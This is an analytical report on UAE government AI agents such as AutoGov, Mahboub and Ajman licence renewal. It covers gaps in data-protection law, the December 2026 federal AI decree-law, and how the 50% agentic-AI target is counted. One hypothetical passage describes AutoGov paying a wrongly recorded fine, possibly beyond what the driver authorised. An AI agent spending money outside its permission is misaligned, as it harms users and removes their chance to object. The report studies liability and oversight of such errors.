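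Unlike a department, an insurer that sells policies through TAMM would normally have to follow the law for its own customer records. But the exemption for government data might still cover a vehicle record that the insurer receives from a department. The law firm CMS finds the term "government data" unclear and presumes that it includes such data when third parties hold it. Public ownership alone doesn't seem to exempt a company, because the law's definition of an establishment includes companies that a government wholly owns. Health and banking data also fall outside the law where other legislation already regulates them.

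For companies that the law does cover, enforcement has barely begun. The Cabinet was supposed to issue executive regulations within six months, but more than four years later it still hadn't, according to Al Tamimi's *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data* (published after June 2026). Companies get six months to comply once the regulations are issued, so that period hadn't started. The law directs complaints to the UAE Data Office, which never became fully operational, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026).

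The new authority in that title, which Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announced on 14 June 2026, absorbs the Data Office, the federal AI office and the digital government arm of the telecommunications regulator. Morgan Lewis expects it to take over the unfinished regulations but doesn't know how soon. Al Tamimi said it wasn't yet clear whether the authority could make and enforce rules, or how it would work with the emirates' regulators. Both firms say its compliance role covers federal entities, so it may not handle complaints about TAMM.

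### The federal AI law of December 2026 and emirate rules

On 8 December 2026, Al Bayan reported a federal decree-law on the use of AI by federal bodies. The law covers AI agents, which can choose a course of action or use other tools to carry it out, but not AI that only generates content, analyses information or makes suggestions.

Federal bodies can now use such systems to exercise their powers and make decisions without first amending every relevant law. The body remains responsible, and using AI doesn't count as delegating power to the system. Where the law leaves a decision to an official's discretion, AI may analyse the case and recommend an outcome but can't replace the official. For other decisions, the amount of human review depends on the use, the risk and the system's autonomy. A low-risk renewal might therefore need only occasional checks, if the Cabinet's detailed rules allow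 it.

Two provisions would help someone with a wrong charge. The body has to tell a person if AI played a substantial part in preparing a decision that has legal effects for them, subject to limits such as confidentiality and security. The use of AI also can't reduce existing rights to object, appeal or ask for a review. Al Bayan doesn't report any new right to a refund or compensation.

As Al Bayan describes it, the law covers federal bodies, their committees, and others they entrust with government work. The description doesn't mention emirate departments acting under their own powers, so the law probably doesn't apply to a Dubai vehicle registration or an Ajman trade licence. AutoGov's renewal of the national identity card is the most likely to be covered, because a federal authority issues the card. If it is, the law could guarantee disclosure for that renewal but not for others in the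 same app.

The emirates have some rules of their own. One aim of Dubai's data law is to protect data and individual privacy, according to *Data protection laws*, a page on the UAE government's official portal. This aim applies more obviously to how the RTA uses a driver's records than to how it corrects a payment. In August, Ajman was still preparing its common framework for AI projects. Abu Dhabi has detailed rules for sharing health records, which have also been criticised.

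### An automatic payment of a wrong fine

In a hypothetical case, an Abu Dhabi driver has authorised AutoGov to renew a car's registration. A camera misreads another car's number plate, and the police fine the driver AED 600. AutoGov finds the fine, pays it so the renewal can go ahead, and sends a receipt. The DGE hasn't said whether AutoGov pays fines as part of a renewal.

Responsibility for the error depends largely on what the driver agreed to. If the authorisation covered "any amounts due for renewal", AutoGov did what the driver had allowed, and whoever recorded the fine is responsible for the mistake. If it covered only the registration fee, AutoGov went beyond its permission. The driver might need a copy of the settings, possibly from a year earlier, to know which applies.

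The table shows who would probably be responsible for this and similar errors. It is an interpretation of the federal rules, since neither of the 2021 decree-laws has specific rules for mistakes by government agents.

| What went wrong | Who is probably responsible | Where the customer would start | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fine was wrong, but AutoGov had permission to pay it | The body that recorded the fine | That body's objection procedure | Whether payment counts as accepting the fine |
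| AutoGov paid something outside its permission | The DGE | TAMM's customer support | Who returns the money, and how quickly |
| A thief used the customer's UAE PASS | The customer, if careless or slow to report it; otherwise perhaps the department or the identity provider | The identity provider and the department | Who bears the loss during the investigation |
| The customer forgot to cancel an unwanted renewal | The customer | The body that received the fee | Whether the fee is refundable |

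In the first case, the driver has to contest the fine after paying it. That may be possible, but there could be a deadline, which might run from the date of the fine instead of the date the driver noticed the receipt. Before AutoGov, the driver would have seen the fine and could have objected before paying. Now, even if the driver eventually gets everything back, they are without the money while they contest the fine.

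The driver could also seek compensation under general civil law. Al Tamimi includes the Civil Transactions Law among the existing laws that apply to AI, and Thomson Reuters' *Key Legal Updates in the UAE* (2026) lists a new version of it in the first quarter of the year. But hardly anyone would go to court over AED 600, so for errors of this size a quick complaints procedure matters more than the details of liability law. The DGE could set one up without waiting for new legislation.

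Errors are easier to catch with Mahboub and the Ajman service, because the customer should see the amount before paying. A Dubai driver who notices a wrong fine can stop and use the RTA's separate service for contesting violations. A customer who approves the payment without noticing the error will find it harder to dispute, since the approval is evidence of consent. But that approval shouldn't excuse a department that charged the wrong fee.

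### Privacy, trust and the role of the monarchy

The most specific privacy objection concerns medical records. Malaffi, the data exchange that Abu Dhabi's health facilities generally must join, held 3.5 billion clinical records from over 3,000 facilities by August 2025. Rashid reports that facilities can share data through it without a patient's written consent. Patients can ask the provider that collected their records to limit sharing. It is less clear what permission is needed to use the records with AI later, or whether a patient can refuse AI analysis while still letting doctors see them.

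Ruba Al Hassan of the DGE stressed that AutoGov is optional, but that doesn't answer this objection, because a patient who never switches it on may still have records in Malaffi. More relevantly, she said that AI can show a doctor the patient's history and risks, but diagnosis and treatment remain the doctor's job, "because the doctor can add context". This limits what the AI decides, but it doesn't restrict which records the AI can read.

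Stanciuc objects that Abu Dhabi's model works only because an absolute monarchy can rebuild the state in a way that no democracy could. This goes too far for single services, since Austria pays family allowance without an application and Western Australia renews vehicle licences by direct debit. The objection is more convincing about speed and scale. Abu Dhabi can require its departments to take part, and the federal government has just opened decision-making by AI to all its bodies with a single decree-law. A parliament could pass the same law, but probably after a longer public debate about refunds and appeals.

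Accountability is the more serious part of the objection. Abu Dhabi's residents can't vote against the emirate's rulers if a badly designed service loses them money, so they depend more than voters elsewhere on complaints procedures, courts and officials' willingness to publish mistakes. The record of kept promises that Al Hassan cites is a sensible reason to try AutoGov, but a driver who loses AED 600 to an error still needs a way to recover it.

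People in the UAE have raised the same questions. In an October column in Al Bayan, Nidal Al Tunaiji asked who would review an algorithm's decision about someone's future, and who would take responsibility if it was wrong. Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* (2026) reports a related warning from experts, who want governance frameworks to become working controls rather than remain policy documents.

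Officials have replied mainly with principles. Al Hassan (2026), in *When AI lightens the workload, decisions get heavier*, writes that institutions must maintain human judgement and accountability to preserve trust. Al Naqbi (2026), in *We need AI to make government more human, not less*, argues that AI will free employees for more complex human tasks instead of replacing them. Reviewing the wrong fine is one such task, since somebody may need to look at the photograph and compare the two cars. But the freed time helps the driver only if the government assigns those employees to complaints and gives them the power to cancel the fine.

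In October, Sky News Arabia reported that Omar Al Olama, the federal minister for AI, had revealed an "agent control tower" for following AI decisions, part of an approach that is also meant to protect individuals. Such a system might detect an agent paying the same fine twice, or a sudden jump in payments across thousands of accounts. It would be much less likely to detect a payment caused by one misread number plate, because the payment would look normal. It is also unclear whether agents that the emirates run, such as AutoGov, will be connected to it.

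### Why a lack of known failures proves little

Without error rates, an absence of publicly known failures would be weak evidence that the services are safe. The new Mahboub and the Ajman service may have had very few users. AutoGov has been running longer, but its users are meant to forget about it, and some may never check a small payment. Those who find an error may get a refund from customer support without the error becoming public.

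Regulators' decisions are another usual source of evidence, because they record individual complaints. The UAE's two financial free zones, in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, have their own data protection commissioners, and Morgan Lewis describes both as actively issuing decisions and sanctions. The federal Data Office never reached that stage, and the exemption for government bodies would have prevented it from handling complaints about TAMM, Mahboub or Ajman's licences anyway.

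## Whether these services count towards the target

The federal government will judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt agentic AI, but it doesn't appear to have published how it will measure progress towards its 50% target. Whether AutoGov, Mahboub and Ajman's licence renewal help to meet the target depends on what the government counts and whose services it includes.

### What the half refers to

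Dubai Media Office gave three versions of the target in its April 2026 announcement. The headline referred to 50% of "government sectors". The office then quoted the Prime Minister on "sectors and services", and later described the project as covering "sectors, services, and operations".

Sectors, services and operations are very different things to count. A sector might be health or transport. A service is something a person can apply for, such as a passport renewal, and an operation could be almost any work inside a ministry, including its payroll. The release didn't define these terms or explain whether the government wants half of each or half of the combined total.

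In May the Cabinet told ministries to convert "at least 50 per cent of the federal services and operations", according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. This wording no longer mentioned sectors, and it made 50 per cent a minimum. In June, Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, spoke of "operations, procedures and services", according to Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026). By August the wording was "operations, services, and tasks", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*.

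These changes in wording probably reflect loose drafting rather than a gradual move from large units to small ones. Al Bayan went back to sectors, services and operations in September. In late November, Gokulan wrote of half of "government operations", while Faisal wrote of "sectors, services and processes".

Newspapers often shortened the list. "Half of UAE government services will be delivered using cutting-edge AI agents", The National reported in April. Al Amir's *UAE to move 50% of government services to AI within two years* used the short version in the headline and the full list in the text. Fast Company Middle East wrote 50% of "federal entities", which would be much easier to achieve, because one agent in each of half the ministries might be enough. WAM's October report also said half of government services, which readers will naturally take to mean the services they use themselves.

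### How the unit changes the result

Suppose a ministry offers ten services, handles 100,000 transactions a year and divides its employees' work into 40 kinds of task. It is considering three plans. The first puts an agent on licence renewals, its most popular service. The second puts agents on five permits that hardly anyone requests, and the third uses agents only for back-office work such as procurement and payroll.

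| What the ministry counts | Total | Renewals only | Five rare permits | Back office only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 10 | 1 (10%) | 5 (50%) | 0 (0%) |
| Transactions a year | 100,000 | 70,000 (70%) | 4,000 (4%) | 0 (0%) |
| Kinds of internal task | 40 | 4 (10%) | 10 (25%) | 22 (55%) |

Each plan reaches half on only one of the three measures. The first plan would help the most customers, and no customer would notice the third.

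If the ministry counted services and tasks together, it would have 50 items. The back-office plan would cover 44% of them and the renewals plan 10%, although the renewals plan changes 70% of what the public does with the ministry. Most ministries probably have more internal tasks than public services, so a combined count would generally favour back-office work.

Counting transactions is also difficult because it requires deciding when AI has done the work. If the federal government used "autonomous" as broadly as Abu Dhabi seems to for TAMM, a good online form might be enough to reach the target. The problem is worse with smaller units, such as decisions. Presight, an Abu Dhabi AI company, told The National that it processes two million decisions a day within the UAE government. That is about 730 million a year, but the total depends heavily on what Presight counts as a decision.

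### Baselines, tests and progress figures

Ministers probably have a baseline that the public hasn't seen. The first phase of the project included an inventory and assessment of government services, operations and tasks, according to Al Bayan's report of a ministerial council meeting in September. Participants in the August workshop discussed ways of classifying tasks. The Cabinet had also approved a list of federal services to convert first, grouped into services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public.

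The reports of these meetings don't give totals. In October the council reviewed the results of connecting ministries to the shared AI platform, along with projects still in development, but Al Bayan's account doesn't include the number of ministries or projects. The April and May announcements don't give a starting percentage either.

The May framework leaves much of the measurement to the ministries. Each forms a team under its own minister, and the team sets targets and indicators. A minister who wanted a good assessment could choose the most favourable row of the table above, unless the national committee in charge of the project imposes a common rule.

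Two of the bodies leading the project have already set goals in different units. Sharjah24 reports that the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs plans to convert 75% of its "operations and specialised functions", and the Presidential Court 75% of its "services". Both goals are more ambitious than the national one, but averaging them would be of little use.

It is also unclear how much of a service an agent has to carry out for the service to count. The government's definition of agentic AI doesn't settle whether a permit counts if an agent prepares the whole file and an employee makes the decision. Al Bayan's September article describes the models in the target as "self-executing" and self-directing. A strict reading might exclude Ajman's renewal, in which the owner decides at every main step.

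The strategy the Cabinet approved in November may contain a counting rule, but the figures in Faisal's summary measure speed, quality and accuracy. The government wants to at least halve the time its operations take and to improve their quality and accuracy by 90%. The first goal is easy to check if the government publishes the old times. For example, a permit that took four days in April 2026 would meet the goal if it takes two in April 2028. The second is harder to interpret, because a process that gets 95% of cases right can't become 90% more accurate. It probably means cutting errors by 90%, which in this case would reduce them from 5% to 0.5%.

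The simplest progress report would be the Cabinet's list of first-phase services. Each service that an agent now handles would have a date beside it and the share of cases the agent completes. According to the official portal, there are 1,913 federal digital services, so half would be about 957.

### Whether emirate services count

These services probably don't count towards the target. At a government retreat on 20 May, Al Gergawi presented the project as a system "for the federal government", according to Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026). The Cabinet's May decision and Al Gergawi's June statement also describe the target as federal, and none of the three includes emirate departments.

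The phrase "UAE Government" causes some of the confusion, because it can sound like every government in the country but usually refers to the federal one. In November, according to Aletihad's Arabic headline, the Cabinet made the new assistant Mira the "unified and exclusive" platform for UAE government services. If that included the emirates' own services, Abu Dhabi would have to give up TAMM and Dubai would have to give up Dubai Now. Abu Dhabi had just started selling TAMM's technology abroad, so the Cabinet almost certainly meant federal services.

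WAM most likely chose the three services to illustrate a national trend. That is reasonable for a news agency, but it doesn't mean the services count towards the Cabinet's 50% target.

AutoGov's renewal of national identity cards is a possible exception, because a federal authority issues the card. If that authority let an agent handle renewals, it could count the service as its own, whether residents used TAMM or a federal app. The credit would then belong more to the authority's system than to AutoGov.

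Including the three would hardly change the result. Officials and analysts have named five kinds of task for AutoGov, the RTA counts five licensing services for the new Mahboub, and Ajman has one. That makes 11 on a generous count. But if the government included local services, it would have to count all of them. The country has more than 6,000 digital services, so the number needed to meet the target would rise from about 957 to more than 3,000.

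The three services fit better into their own governments' plans. Mahboub clearly counts towards the RTA's own 50% target, which is due about four months before the federal one. Abu Dhabi aims for 200 AI solutions and Ajman for 100 AI initiatives. These are numbers of projects, so neither emirate could convert its total into a share of services without more information.

### The first federal agents

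So far, the work that is clearly part of the national effort has done less for the public directly than the emirates promise their three services will do.

| Work | Whom it serves | In use by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Four federal agents, May | Government employees | Launched; extent of use unclear |
| Training for 80,000 employees | Government employees | Under way; number trained unclear |
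| Strategy workshop, August | Federal officials | Completed |
| FedAI, the shared platform | Federal bodies that build agents | Bodies were being connected in October |
| Mira | The public | No; phased release from March 2027 |
| Dubai's accelerator, October | Dubai government bodies, to improve public services | Started; results not yet known |

The first four agents came out on the day of the May retreat. According to The National, the tax agent helps verify and review data to speed up audits. The procurement agent supports the teams that buy goods and services for the state, and the technical support agent manages IT services and helps staff fix faults.

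The fourth, for "customer happiness", finds information for the employees who answer customers so that they can reply faster, although its name suggests a public service. A taxpayer or caller may benefit from these tools without using one.

The customer happiness agent may not be an agent under the government's own rules, because the federal law reported on 8 December excludes AI that only analyses information or makes suggestions. Finding information for an employee seems to fall under that exclusion, although the agent may do more than the short description suggests. It could still count towards the target as an operation or a task, which is another reason the choice of unit matters.

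### Training and the August workshop

The training programme covers everyone from ministers to new employees, in five groups: leaders, technical staff, specialists, the general workforce and people who will train others. The government also plans a learning platform that adapts to each employee's job and current skills. In late November the government was still adding partners. Ata (2026), in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*, reports that nine companies will support the programme.

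The government intends to train 80,000 employees. Completing the training wouldn't by itself convert any services, though employees who understand the tools may be better at choosing which services to convert and at noticing an agent's mistakes.

The August workshop was less closely related to public services. It covered strategy, forecasting, policy and government performance, and Huda Al Hashimi, the deputy minister responsible for strategy, described it as the operational start of using AI models in that work. An agent that drafts a policy brief could count towards the target if the target covers "operations, services, and tasks", but not if it covers only "services", as in WAM's wording.

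### FedAI and its 17 partners

According to CairoScene's *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform* (2026), FedAI, the shared platform for federal AI agents, runs on government-controlled infrastructure, and federal bodies can share solutions that work.

The launch is hard to date, as with several of the emirates' services. The ministerial council discussed FedAI in September as one of the strategy's projects, and in October it reviewed the results of connecting ministries to the platform. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) reported that FedAI was unveiled at the Cabinet meeting of 25 November. Seventeen partners joined the UAE's agentic AI ecosystem two days later. TAG 91.1's *H.H. Sheikh Hamdan witnesses 17 partners joining UAE Agentic AI ecosystem* calls them the "first group", so more will probably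 follow.

The number of partners is a poor guide to progress. A new partner gives ministries more models and tools to choose from, but a ministry still has to rewrite its procedures and connect its records before an agent can issue anything.

FedAI could eventually help with the counting. Faisal reports that the government will run at least 90% of its agentic models and systems on secure government infrastructure, under a control tower that AI systems and human reviewers audit continuously. Such a system should have a record of which agents are running and what they have completed, which is most of the information needed to calculate progress towards the target.

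### Mira

Mira is the first part of the federal programme meant for the public to use directly. The Prime Minister unveiled it on 23 November 2026. Saseendran (2026), in *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*, describes an assistant that lets people explain what they need in their own language, without knowing which ministry is responsible. Mira is supposed to draw on information the government already holds, prepare the necessary documents and coordinate the process.

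The first services will cover residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare. The government plans to add the rest in phases and to have all its services on Mira by the end of 2027.

That date is about four months before the deadline for the 50% target. The government presumably has a stricter test for an agentic service than availability through Mira. Otherwise it would reach 100% before it was due to reach 50%, and it would have set a higher target. If Mira only opened the right service, as Dubai AI does, every federal service could be available by chat while agents completed far fewer of them.

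The Ministry of Industry and Advanced Technology has already integrated 19 services with Mira and cut transaction times from five days to five minutes, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Agentic AI cuts UAE industrial service processing to five minutes*. Mira's release starts only in March 2027, so the five-minute figure may come from tests or from a limited group of users. Most of the original five days was probably spent waiting for someone to open the file, so even a simple automatic check could have saved much of the time.

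If all nineteen services qualified, they would be about 2% of the 957 needed to reach the halfway mark. They are still a better example of progress towards the target than anything in WAM's report, because they are federal services and the ministry has given a number.

### Dubai's accelerator

As with Mahboub, it is unclear whether Dubai's accelerator counts towards the federal target, because it belongs to the emirate. The Dubai Future Foundation, a government body that promotes new technology, runs the accelerator, which is meant to transform public-facing services, according to The National.

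The hundreds of cases the foundation will assess are still proposals, so they shouldn't be counted as working agents. With 33 entities taking part, even 330 cases would average only ten per entity, and some will probably need an ordinary script or a shorter form rather than an agent. If the foundation publishes the rejected cases with its reasons, other governments will have a better idea of where agents are worth using.
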